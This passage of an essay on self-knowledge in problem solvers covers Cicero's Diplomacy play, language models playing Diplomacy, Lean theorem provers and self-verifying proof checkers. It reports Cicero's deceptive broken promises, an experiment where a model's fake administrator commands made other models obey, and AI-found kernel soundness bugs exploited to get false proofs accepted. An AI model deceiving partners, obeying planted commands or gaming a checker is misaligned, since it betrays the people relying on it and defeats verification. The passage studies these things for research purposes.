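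The 2024 games are better evidence than one anecdote of how much this gap mattered, because the players knew they faced a program and became good at spotting it. They marked 273 of roughly 5,150 messages to Cicero as lies, or about 5%, compared with 45 of about 2,280 messages to each other, or 2%. Wongkamjan and colleagues think people lied to Cicero more because they believed it held no grudges. Opponents treated Cicero differently because it was a program, so what it was had become part of the problem it had to solve. Cicero kept basing its plans on human habits and still won most of the games.

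### Honest plans and broken promises

Cicero's developers wrote that they had made its dialogue "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes a more exact description from one of them, Mike Lewis. He said Cicero was designed never to backstab intentionally, because its messages match the actions it currently plans, but added that "sometimes it changes its mind".

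Park and colleagues reject the claim that Cicero is honest. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth, a definition that doesn't require a program to have beliefs of its own. In the game transcripts, they found that Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would help defend it, and told Germany that England was convinced. They argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because the plan with Germany came first. In another game, Cicero attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement, and said that it had expected Russia to attack first.

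By this definition, the North Sea promise is a convincing example of deception, but it doesn't show that anything in Cicero selected a lie for its effect. Cicero's filter for messages that conflict with its plan caught only 65% of them in a test, so a false promise could slip through. We can't tell from the transcripts whether this one did. Wongkamjan and colleagues detected broken commitments less often in Cicero's messages to people (0.8%) than in people's messages to each other (1.5%). But about half of the cases their method flagged were false alarms, and it could not detect the betrayal of a general alliance.

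The ordinary broken promises have a simpler cause. An intent describes what Cicero will do if nobody sends another message, but a promise is about what it will do after everyone has finished talking. Cicero can therefore report its plan accurately and still mislead, because the intent includes no estimate of how likely the plan is to change over the next few messages. If Cicero had a record of how often its plans change, like the one Stockfish keeps of its preferred move, it could use it to decide which promises not to make. Having this information about itself would make Cicero more honest, although it might not win more often.

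### Language models at the board

General-purpose language models learn in training that they are language models, and they can often state this correctly. Cicero misdescribed itself in its reply about the phone call. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets general-purpose models play the full game without special training. The software describes the board in text, lists the legal orders, and keeps a private diary and a table of friends and enemies for each player. The researchers tested each model in 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model.

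Larger models generally scored higher, but between 6% and 14% of the orders were invalid. OpenAI's o3 did best, followed by Kimi-K2. Without messages, o3 led by 3.1 points on a score that combines survival, supply centres and speed of victory. With messages, it led by 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their territory. That is possible, but with 20 games per setting, the two leads may not really differ.

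Better instructions about the game had a much larger effect. When the researchers told the models to attack more and explained how to support an attack, Devstral-Small went from winning 3 games out of 10 as France to winning 9. This advice was about Diplomacy and would have been just as useful to any other player that held back too much. The diary records a player's own plans, but another model could take over for that player halfway through the game and use the diary unchanged.

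The nature of the players did matter in one experiment. Every power began by regarding Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had to win the others over by a particular method. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reasoned argument or appeals to fairness. In another condition, Turkey could insert a fake administrator's command that ordered the recipient to obey. This succeeded about as often as the best honest or dishonest argument and shifted the recipients' allegiance more than twice as far. The recipients were all copies of Mistral-Small, and a person would probably have dismissed the command.

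A player that knew it was a language model, and that language models tend to obey such commands, could decide to ignore them. Knowledge of itself as an object in the world would then be directly useful in the game. But Mistral-Small's failure doesn't show that it lacked this knowledge, because it may have had the knowledge and not applied it. A model also wouldn't need self-knowledge to resist the commands if a programmer blocked them with a filter.

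None of these experiments varied the models' self-knowledge, so they don't show whether it changes how the models play. Researchers could test this without running full games by replaying single turns, as was done with Turkey. Before a negotiation, a model could forecast the orders it will submit afterwards, and a second model of equal strength could forecast those orders from the same diary and board. The two could then swap roles. If each model predicted its own orders more accurately than the other did, each would have information about itself that the game record does not contain. Researchers could then show each model its own forecast before it made any promises, and count how many promises it broke.

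## Theorem provers built on language models

Whether a proof is correct depends only on the statement, the axioms and the rules of logic. Unlike Diplomacy, mathematics is therefore a closed domain, and a program can prove theorems without any information about people, computers or itself. For decades the best theorem provers had no such information. The best ones today are built on general-purpose language models, which have learned from text about all three.

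### How a classical prover works

A *saturation prover* works by contradiction. It adds the opposite of the claim to the axioms and draws consequences until two of them conflict. Suppose it has to prove that 3 divides 12, and starts with these statements:

1. If x divides y and y divides z, then x divides z.
2. 3 divides 6.
3. 6 divides 12.
4. 3 does not divide 12.

Statements 1 and 2 imply "if 6 divides z, then 3 divides z". Together with statement 3, this implies "3 divides 12", which contradicts statement 4, so the claim follows from the first three statements. The prover could also have combined statements 1 and 3 into "if 12 divides z, then 6 divides z", which is correct but doesn't help prove the claim. On a hard problem, almost everything the prover derives is useless in this way.

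The prover usually keeps one list of statements it has already combined with each other and another of statements still waiting. It takes a statement from the waiting list, combines it with everything on the first list, and adds any results it doesn't already have to the waiting list. It mostly picks short statements, but occasionally picks the oldest so that none waits forever. If the waiting list runs out before a contradiction appears, the claim does not follow from the axioms.

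In 1996 William McCune's prover EQP settled a question from the 1930s in roughly this way. Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Herbert Robbins had asked whether three equations are enough to define it. Two of them say that order and grouping don't matter when one joins things with "or", and the third is

¬(¬(x ∨ y) ∨ ¬(x ∨ ¬y)) = x

EQP showed that they are enough. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, classes EQP's result with brute-force search, because the computer proposed no new ideas and only calculated faster than a person. The procedure uses no information about mathematicians or the machine it runs on. Like AlphaZero's visit counts, a statement's age is a fact about the run only in a minimal sense.

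### Proof as a game in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant, software in which people or programs write proofs in a formal language and a small kernel checks every step. Its shared library, Mathlib, contains more than 267,000 theorems and 127,000 definitions, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

Someone proving a theorem in Lean starts with a *goal* and applies *tactics*, which are commands that replace a goal with simpler ones. Take the claim that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. Lean defines addition by the rules a + 0 = a and a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1, neither of which proves the claim directly. The induction tactic splits the claim into two goals. The first, 0 + 0 = 0, follows from the first rule. The second is 0 + (n + 1) = n + 1, with 0 + n = n as an assumption. The second rule turns its left side into (0 + n) + 1,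 the assumption turns that into n + 1, and no goals remain. If a tactic doesn't apply, Lean returns an error.

For a learning program, proving a theorem in Lean is like a game in which the goals are the position, the tactics are the moves, and Lean supplies the rules. There is no opponent, and the program can try any number of lines without committing to a move. But when a tactic splits a goal, the program has to prove all the resulting goals.

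### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof plays this game much as AlphaZero plays chess. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe its training in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. They first trained its network of 3 billion adjustable numbers to predict text, using 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and then to imitate 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. AlphaProof needed far more practice problems than people had written in Lean, so the researchers used a language model to translate ordinary mathematical problems into millions of formal ones. A mistranslated problem is still usable for practice but may be false, so AlphaProof tries to disprove the statement in half its attempts.

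At each goal, the network generates six tactics and estimates the distance to the end of the proof. Lean runs the tactics, and the program drops those that fail. The search builds a tree using a rule like AlphaZero's, and it can return to a goal later to get more tactics. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a smaller prover whose search closely follows AlphaProof's. In this prover, the value of a position is minus the depth of the remaining proof. If a tactic leaves one goal that needs two more steps and another that needs seven, the value is −7, because the longest branch sets the depth. When the search completes a proof, the proof's steps become training data for the network.

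For the hardest problems, AlphaProof goes on learning after it has seen the problem. It generates millions of variants, such as special cases, practises on them, and returns to the original with a network adapted to it. On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Hubert and colleagues report the following solve rates, where a TPU is one of Google's AI chips:

| Computing per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
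|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days, with variants | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days, with variants | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. Combined with a separate geometry program, it earned a silver medallist's score. However, AlphaProof needed days of computation, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

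### General models in a loop with Lean

A year later, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal scores with proofs in ordinary language, without Lean. Harmonic also got a gold-medal score with Aristotle, which combines a specially trained proof-search model with a component that reasons informally. ByteDance moved further towards general methods with Seed-Prover 1.5, a model trained to call Lean and other tools as it works.

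Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent*, replaced the specially trained prover with Claude Opus 4.5, a general model, and gave it access to Lean inside an ordinary coding program. The model writes a proof, reads the error messages and revises. It can also search Mathlib, ask another language model a question, or call an *informal prover*, in which one copy of Gemini writes a solution in words and another criticises it. The informal prover accepts a solution only if it passes three separate checks.

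*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise used a general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but gave it a fixed procedure. LEAP first tries to prove a goal directly. If that fails, it drafts a plan in words, turns the plan into smaller lemmas, and uses Lean to confirm that the lemmas would be enough to prove the goal. It then treats each lemma as a new goal. A shared record of all goals and lemmas lets one branch of the search reuse what another has proved.

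Both groups tested their systems on the 2025 Putnam Competition, a contest for North American undergraduates in which the median score was 2 out of 120. Kung and colleagues also built Lean-IMO-Bench, 60 olympiad-style problems that experts formalised by hand, half of them "Basic" and half "Advanced". For comparison, they ran Gemini without LEAP, the specialised model Goedel-Prover-V2, and Hilbert, which combines that model with Gemini.

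| System | Budget | Putnam 2025 | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 128 attempts per problem | 0 of 12 | 10.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 128 attempts per problem | 0 of 12 | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Hilbert | 2 runs | 4 of 12 | 36.6% | 6.6% |
| Aristotle | 2 runs | 9 of 12 | 76.7% | 20.0% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 30 to 540 minutes per solved problem | 11 of 12 | – | – |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Putnam: about $50 per problem, but $300 and $1,000 for two; Lean-IMO-Bench: 2 runs | 12 of 12 | 76.7% | 43.3% |
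| LEAP | 2 runs | 12 of 12 | 83.3% | 56.7% |

The systems' budgets differ too much for a strict ranking. Aristotle solved ten Putnam problems in the results cited by Liu and colleagues, but nine in LEAP's comparison. LEAP took 822 minutes in total for the twelve problems and Numina-Lean-Agent took 3,889, but Numina-Lean-Agent ran its steps one at a time, so these times don't show which system used more computing.

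However, the procedure around the model matters a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of the Putnam problems in 128 independent attempts but solved all of them inside LEAP. When Kung and colleagues stopped branches from sharing lemmas, LEAP's score on the Advanced problems fell from 56.7% to 40.0%. Numina-Lean-Agent solved only four Putnam problems without the informal prover, but with it solved all except A5, which asks for a proof that permutations of a certain kind are most numerous when they alternate between going up and down.

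### The mathematical results of 2026

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle together solved problem 728 on the list of questions left by Paul Erdős. Unlike competition problems, this one has no known earlier solution. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an informal argument and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's successor to AlphaProof, similarly divides the work between a general model and a specialised prover, and it solved nine Erdős problems. Kung and colleagues then gave LEAP the formal statements of the same nine problems, without the proofs or web access, and it proved them all using only a general model.

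Results without a formal check are much less reliable. DeepMind also ran Aletheia, an agent that writes proofs in ordinary language, on 700 Erdős problems. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that graders found only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions "meaningfully correct". People also still do much of the work. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) analyses the community's register of AI contributions to these problems, which has more entries for significant human collaboration than for AI working alone.

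OpenAI's results attracted more attention. On 1 August it published solutions to ten open problems, all with Lean proofs, but researchers in the field said key ideas may have come from their own unpublished work. In October it released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. Liu reports that about half were unverified at release, and that within days OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen.

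On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood series, lie on one line. This determines how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code with a four-page note. He had directed the search for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). In the note, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

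### What Lean checked and what people checked

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement says what its author meant. For example, subtraction on the natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who forgets this might write that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n, which is false in Lean because n = 0 gives 1. A more dangerous mistake is to write assumptions that contradict each other, because Lean will then accept a proof of any conclusion. Ju and colleagues point out that people still have to check the main statement and the definitions behind it after Lean accepts a proof.

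This check is unusually strong for the Riemann Hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) gave a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, gives four grounds for confidence: experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement in Mathlib, dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several separate checkers accepted the proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Those theorems include a version of the hypothesis for a wider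 family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

The Fields medallist James Maynard says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) that no human fully understands the proof. By December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive its million-dollar prize. Its president said the prize's rules predate AI.

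Two results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, are less secure. In September OpenAI published a proof, with about 230,000 lines of Lean, that solutions can break down in finite time if an outside force acts on the fluid. Liu reports a dispute over whether the proof's formal statement matches the informal one. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof for the harder case without a force. When Liu wrote his notes later that month, nobody had independently checked this second proof, and Buckmaster and Alpöge had not released its numerical part.

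### Whether the self-knowledge helps

Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models learned about AI from their training text, so they are poor examples of solvers without a self-model, as are the language models that played Diplomacy. A critic of the necessity claim can cite EQP or Deep Blue, but can't cite the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as the work of a system without a self-model.

A proof by one of these models is also not evidence that proving theorems depends on information about the solver. The same training text covers football and cookery, and the proof doesn't show that number theory depends on those subjects either. The models contain information about themselves, and it identifies them in particular, but whether they use it when they prove theorems is unknown.

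Of the provers built on language models, NanoProof comes closest to having no general pretraining. Kripner and Straka trained it from scratch on 10 billion tokens of web text about mathematics and code, then on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, and finally had it practise on about 97,000 translated problems. With 16 attempts at each problem, it solved 50.8% of MiniF2F, a standard test that mixes olympiad and undergraduate problems. Seed-Prover, the predecessor of Seed-Prover 1.5, solved 99.6%, and NanoProof isn't strong enough for Putnam or IMO problems. But NanoProof used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing, which could easily account for the difference. Its training text also wasn't purely formal, and some of the web pages may well have mentioned AI.

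Kung and colleagues compared a general model with a specialised one more directly, giving Gemini 3.1 Pro and Goedel-Prover-V2 a single attempt at each Basic problem with up to 20 rounds of feedback from Lean. Gemini solved 36.6%, up from 20.0% with 128 separate attempts and no feedback. Goedel-Prover-V2 fell from 10.0% to 6.6%. General training seems to help a model use error messages, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of self-knowledge, because Gemini also follows instructions better, handles longer texts and reasons better in words.

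The choice of general model also makes a large difference. When Kung and colleagues ran Numina-Lean-Agent on Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its score on the Basic problems dropped from 76.7% to 43.3%. Both models can describe themselves, so a gap this large can have causes other than whether a model has that ability.

A better test would train two large models on the same text, with everything about AI removed for one of them, and run both in the same loop with Lean. None of these research groups tried this. If the filtered model proved as many theorems as the other, that would be strong evidence that knowing it is an AI doesn't help a model do mathematics. The STEM AI proposal would require much the same filtering.

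### Deciding when to split a problem or stop

A prover could also benefit from a simpler kind of self-model, an estimate of which problems it can solve. AlphaProof's training procedure includes something similar. A scheduler, which Hubert and colleagues call the *matchmaker*, records the network's results on each theorem and mostly selects theorems that the network proves only some of the time. A theorem that the network has proved 12 times in a row gets a thousandth of the weight. Each attempt starts with a limit of 250 simulations, and every failure raises the limit for that theorem by 17%. The limit is about 1,200 after ten failures and reaches its maximum of 16,000 after 27.

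This record passes all three tests. The training procedure contains it and uses it, and a different network would have failed on different theorems. But the network is never given the record, and the record has most of its effect before AlphaProof is given a new problem. The exception is learning at test time, when the matchmaker schedules practice on the variants and doubles the effort after each failure. It is unclear how much the record contributes. Kripner and Straka use a similar scheduler in NanoProof, but they lacked the computing power to test their system without it.

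LEAP tries to prove a goal without first predicting whether it can, and splits the goal if it fails. Another call to Gemini then reviews the proposed lemmas and rejects those that would not make the problem easier. LEAP needed this reviewer on Putnam problem A5, where eight runs without it failed. In one of them, LEAP expanded the definitions in a goal, reversed the expansion, and ended with a lemma identical to the goal. A reviewer can notice this by comparing the two statements, without any information about the prover. But Kung and colleagues did not test whether the reviewer can tell if a lemma is easier for Gemini in particular.

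Numina-Lean-Agent comes nearer to using such an estimate, because the model itself determines when it is stuck and calls another model for help. Liu and colleagues don't report how well it would do without that option. They found that when its context grows too long, the model follows instructions less well and loses track of the lemma it is supposed to prove. The researchers, rather than the system, recognized this limit and had a separate agent work on the central lemma of A5 by itself, after which the system solved the problem.

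Lean removes much of the need for a prover to judge its own reliability, because it can check whether each attempt is valid. A wrong attempt only wastes time. AlphaFold's users, by contrast, need a confidence score because they have no true structure to compare with the prediction. An outside check can also catch errors that the solver missed in proofs written in ordinary language. Liu reports that OSVerify, an agent he helped to build, found mistakes that OpenAI's model had overlooked in all 11 of the October manuscripts it examined. In OSVerify, one agent proposes possible errors and another tests whether they are real.

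An estimate of its own ability could still save a prover a lot of computing. Numina-Lean-Agent spent 34 hours on A5, and the researchers, rather than the prover, decided to allow $1,000 for the problem instead of $50.

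## Proof checkers that verify themselves

A theorem prover that works with Lean can make bad attempts safely, because Lean rejects them. No similar check protects people from errors in Lean itself. John Harrison asks "Who checks the checker?" in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), a paper about the proof assistant he developed. His answer was to have it verify its own code.

When a proof checker verifies itself, the problem state describes the solver, which the definition of a closed domain rules out. The other conditions still hold. The checker's code does not change while it runs, and whether the checker is correct depends only on that code and the logic it is meant to follow.

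### Proof by reflection

Self-verification grew out of a common way to shorten proofs. Proof by reflection replaces a long formal proof by running a procedure that someone has proved correct. Take the formula (p → q) ∨ (q → p), where → means "implies". It holds whatever p and q are, and a reflective proof of it has four steps:

1. Represent the formula as data. A procedure inside a proof assistant can't take a statement apart, but it can take apart a data structure such as Or(Implies(1, 2), Implies(2, 1)), where 1 and 2 stand for p and q. A function called *meaning* turns the structure back into the statement.
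2. Write a procedure that works on the data. The procedure *valid* tries every way of making the variables true or false, works out the formula each time, and returns "yes" if it always comes out true. With two variables there are four cases. If p is true and q is false, for example, p → q is false but q → p is true, so the whole formula is true.
3. Prove once that the procedure is right. The theorem is that for every structure F, if *valid*(F) returns "yes", then *meaning*(F) is true.
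4. Run the procedure. To prove a particular formula, one gives the kernel the theorem and the structure. The kernel calculates *valid*(F), gets "yes" and accepts the formula.

The third step takes the most work, but nobody has to repeat it for the next formula. The saving grows with the number of variables. The formula (p₁ → p₂) ∨ (p₂ → p₃) ∨ … ∨ (pₙ → p₁) is also always true, and one can prove it either by writing out every case or by reflection.

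| Variables | Cases in a written-out proof | Symbols in the data structure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 39 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 79 |

A person would spot a shortcut, because p₂ → p₃ is true if p₂ is false, and p₁ → p₂ is true if p₂ is true. The procedure *valid* does not use it and still goes through all the cases, so this version saves space but not much time. A cleverer procedure would save both, but somebody would have to prove it correct.

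The best-known use of the method is in proving the Four Colour Theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The proof depends on checking 633 arrangements of regions, which would be far too much work to write out step by step. In the 2000s Georges Gonthier represented the arrangements as data in the proof assistant Coq, proved a checking procedure correct, and had Coq run it.

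Kernels calculate slowly, so Lean has a command, native_decide, that compiles the calculation and runs it as an ordinary program. This is much faster, but it requires trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) describes a system that rejects new proofs containing this command, though proofs can still depend on it through existing libraries. On 100 software verification tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 99 by the benchmark's own rules, but only 87 of its proofs used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

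### What Gödel's theorem rules out

A proof checker is also a procedure that works on data, so one can try to prove that it accepts only correct proofs. If the same checker has to check that proof, Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what can be proved.

A formal system is consistent if none of its proofs ends in a contradiction. Gödel showed that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it can express basic arithmetic and a program could list its axioms. An inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, because it can prove anything. If a checker accepted a proof that its own logic is consistent, that would be a reason to distrust the checker.

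Anyone who wants to verify a checker with its own logic therefore has to compromise. They can add an assumption, prove the consistency of a weaker system, or take the logic for granted and prove only that the program follows its rules.

### HOL Light and Candle

HOL Light implements higher-order logic (HOL), and its kernel has only about 400 lines of code. Harrison proved two results:

- HOL with one extra axiom proves that ordinary HOL is consistent.
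- Ordinary HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

The proofs work by finding sets that can represent every object in HOL. HOL begins with two types of object, truth values and "individuals", and builds further types out of functions between them. Without the axiom of infinity, there may be just one individual. Every type is then finite. For example, there are two truth values, four functions from truth values to truth values, and 2⁴ = 16 functions from those four functions to truth values. One infinite set is therefore large enough to contain all the types, and ordinary HOL can prove that an infinite set exists.

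With the axiom of infinity, there are infinitely many individuals, and HOL cannot prove that any set is large enough to contain all the types built from them. Harrison adds an axiom that such a set exists. Standard set theory proves this, so few mathematicians would object to the axiom.

The second result is useful even though it is too weak to cover the infinite sets that mathematicians need. Almost all the programming errors that people had found in versions of HOL concerned the names of variables. Suppose a function takes a truth value x, ignores it, and returns something else that is also called x but has a different type. If the kernel later changes the second x into a truth value without renaming it, the function returns its input instead. An error like this leads to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity, so the weaker result would exclude it.

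Harrison verified a detailed model of the kernel, not the running program. He translated the code into HOL by hand and left out the rules by which users define new constants and types. The compiler, operating system and hardware still had to be trusted. HOL Light might also have accepted the correctness proof only because of a bug, though Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had met elsewhere would turn up in exactly this proof. HOL Light could also export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant with a similar logic but very different code.

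Later researchers filled most of the gaps using a related proof assistant, HOL4. They added definitions to the model and wrote a verified kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. This work led to Candle, a version of HOL Light whose correctness is proved down to the machine code. Every theorem Candle produces is true in the standard interpretation of HOL, assuming that a large enough universe of sets exists. Users still have to trust HOL4, the mathematical description of the processor, and the processor itself.

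### Milawa's chain of checkers

In *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (2009), Jared Davis used self-verification to make a prover more capable. His prover, Milawa, starts with a simple proof checker, A, which accepts only very small steps. Checker B accepts larger steps, and C accepts still larger ones. The last in the chain is a full theorem prover that simplifies expressions, splits problems into cases and uses induction.

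Suppose checker A can join only two equations at a time. It needs 999 steps to derive a₀ = a₁₀₀₀ from a chain of 1,000 equations, a₀ = a₁, a₁ = a₂ and so on. Checker B might accept the whole chain as one step. Before anyone relies on B, A has to check a proof that every formula B accepts also has a proof that A would accept. This is again proof by reflection, with proofs as the data.

Davis explains on his website, Kookamara, that A verifies B, B verifies C, and so on, so anyone who trusts A can trust the rest. He used the finished prover to find the correctness proofs, but had it write them in a form that A can check, so a fault in the finished prover could not have let a bad proof through.

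Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out this proof because A proves only that B adds nothing to what A could already prove, not that A's own logic is consistent. If A's logic were inconsistent, B would have the same fault, and the proof about B would still hold.

The chain therefore depends on proof checker A. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Magnus Myreen and Jared Davis used HOL4 to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that its kernel, 2,000 lines of Lisp code, follows that logic. Gödel's theorem allows this proof because HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's. Myreen and Davis had already verified a 7,500-line machine-code system for running Lisp programs, which could process a four-gigabyte Milawa proof.

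They then connected the two. The lectures in Myreen's *Computational Reflection, Theorem Provers and Verification* (2019) show the layers, which are the meaning of Milawa's formulas, its rules of inference, the behaviour of Lisp and the behaviour of an x86 processor. The final theorem is that Milawa prints only true theorems when it runs on the verified Lisp system. In a longer version of the paper, Davis and Myreen (2015) write that, to their knowledge, this was the most comprehensive evidence yet for the soundness of any theorem prover. As with Candle, one must still trust HOL4, the processor and the description of the processor.

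### Checking Rocq in Rocq and Lean in Lean

Coq (renamed Rocq in 2025) and Lean have richer logics and larger kernels. In both, a proof is an expression and the statement it proves is the expression's type, so the kernel mainly checks types.

The MetaCoq project, now MetaRocq, describes Rocq's type theory inside Rocq. Its researchers wrote a type checker in Rocq and proved that it accepts exactly the expressions that the theory allows. The theory leaves out some features of the real system, such as modules, and the verified checker is a separate program from the kernel people normally use. The proof assumes that every calculation in the theory ends. Rocq can't prove this assumption, by Gödel's theorem, because it would imply that the theory is consistent.

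Lean's developers hoped that a simpler kernel would avoid the errors that kept turning up in Coq's. Nobody reported a soundness bug, an error that lets the kernel accept a proof of something false, in Lean 3. But Carneiro (2024) reports in *Lean4Lean* that several appeared when the developers extended the kernel to make it faster for Lean 4. He wrote a second type checker in Lean itself. It can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official C++ kernel.

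Lean4Lean is a complete program, but Carneiro has not finished proving it correct, which has been harder than writing it. The proof needs the theorem that an expression has essentially only one type. Carneiro had published a proof of that theorem for Lean 3, but he found a mistake in it while formalising the theory, and he now lists the theorem as a conjecture. He later proved parts of the checker correct and found a soundness bug in the process.

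Carneiro's earlier proof that Lean 3 is consistent does not depend on the faulty step. It assumes standard set theory and the existence of *inaccessible cardinals*, which are infinite sizes too large to reach by the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones. The proof does not carry over directly to Lean 4, because the new features changed the theory.

Consistency also doesn't guarantee truth. If set theory is consistent, it stays consistent when one adds the false axiom that it is inconsistent, because otherwise it could prove its own consistency. The extended theory then proves a false statement about numbers. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) addresses this by comparing Lean with set theory. According to its main result, one can translate any Lean proof about whole numbers, or about sets of them, into a proof in set theory with inaccessible cardinals. A mathematician who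 accepts those axioms then has to accept the conclusion. Building the translator would also produce a Lean kernel verified in a different proof assistant, Isabelle/ZF.

### Several kernels for one proof

People rely mainly on independent kernels to check the very long proofs that language models now write. Lean exports the finished proof to a plain file with no runnable code, and several programs written by different people check that file. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that two days after the Riemann proof appeared, several independent kernels had accepted the whole file while the official kernel was still rechecking it.

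Lean's Kernel Arena compares proof checkers on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. In late November 2026 it listed 36 entries, some variants of one another, written in languages from Rust to COBOL. Nine accepted at least one invalid proof. Lean4Lean accepted none, but it failed to accept seven of the valid ones. That is less serious, because wrongly rejecting a proof wastes time but does not lead people to rely on a false theorem.

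Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be in another. If two kernels each accepted one false proof in a thousand and their errors were unrelated, both would accept only one false proof in a million. This calculation doesn't apply if the proof's author is looking for false proofs that both kernels would wrongly accept.

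In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, produced with the help of AI. It exploited a bug in Lean's official kernel, which skipped a check on certain definitions. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, did make that check but accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. According to skybrian's extracts from *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the old nanoda would accept the part of the proof that the official kernel never looked at. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a short version of the false proof, and nanoda's bug had been fixed the week before.

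According to the postmortem, independent checking still works, because it took two separate bugs to defeat it, but people need up-to-date versions of both kernels. This is reasonable, but kernels are not always as independent as they look. Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had carried over that part of the code. Lean's release notes describe another false proof that both the official kernel and nanoda accepted, although Lean4Lean probably would not have. The notes for Lean 4.34.0 (September 2026) list three more soundness problems, all found by using AI to attack the kernel. A language model that keeps trying until a checker accepts its proof could hit on such a bug without anyone intending it.

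Formally verifying a checker can rule out bugs that every kernel shares. According to a joint statement reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof if set theory is sound.

### Whether the description is a self-model

HOL Light has had a detailed description of its own kernel since 2006, more exact than anything a person knows about their own brain. Yet nothing in the proof about that kernel identifies it as part of the program checking the proof. If the proof is exported to Isabelle/HOL, every line keeps its meaning, but the description is now of a different program from the one checking it. For Isabelle/HOL, this is a closed-domain problem like any other in mathematics, and solving it takes the same kind of steps.

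The Kernel Arena may contain an even clearer case. One of its valid test files is named con-leche, and the checker con-leche accepts it. If the file contains that checker's own code and correctness proof, as the name suggests, then con-leche has verified itself during an ordinary test, and more than twenty other programs have verified con-leche too.

One can object that such a description is not a self-model. HOL Light's kernel doesn't use it, since the kernel would accept the same proofs if someone deleted the file. The description also doesn't single out the running program. Byrnes's self-unaware system could likewise read its own source code without representing the code as its own.

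Milawa is a reply to half of this objection. Once it has the proof that B accepts only what A could prove, it can switch to B and accept steps it would have rejected before. The formal definition of A therefore affects what the program does. If that definition allowed a faulty step that the real A rejects, Milawa could install a B that proves false theorems.

The command that switches checkers connects the description to the running program. Davis wrote it so that a proof about a particular mathematical definition changes the checker in use, and he had to make sure that the definition matched the code. Milawa cannot detect a mismatch between them. By the three tests, Milawa contains information about itself and uses it, but the information identifies Milawa only because Davis set up that connection.

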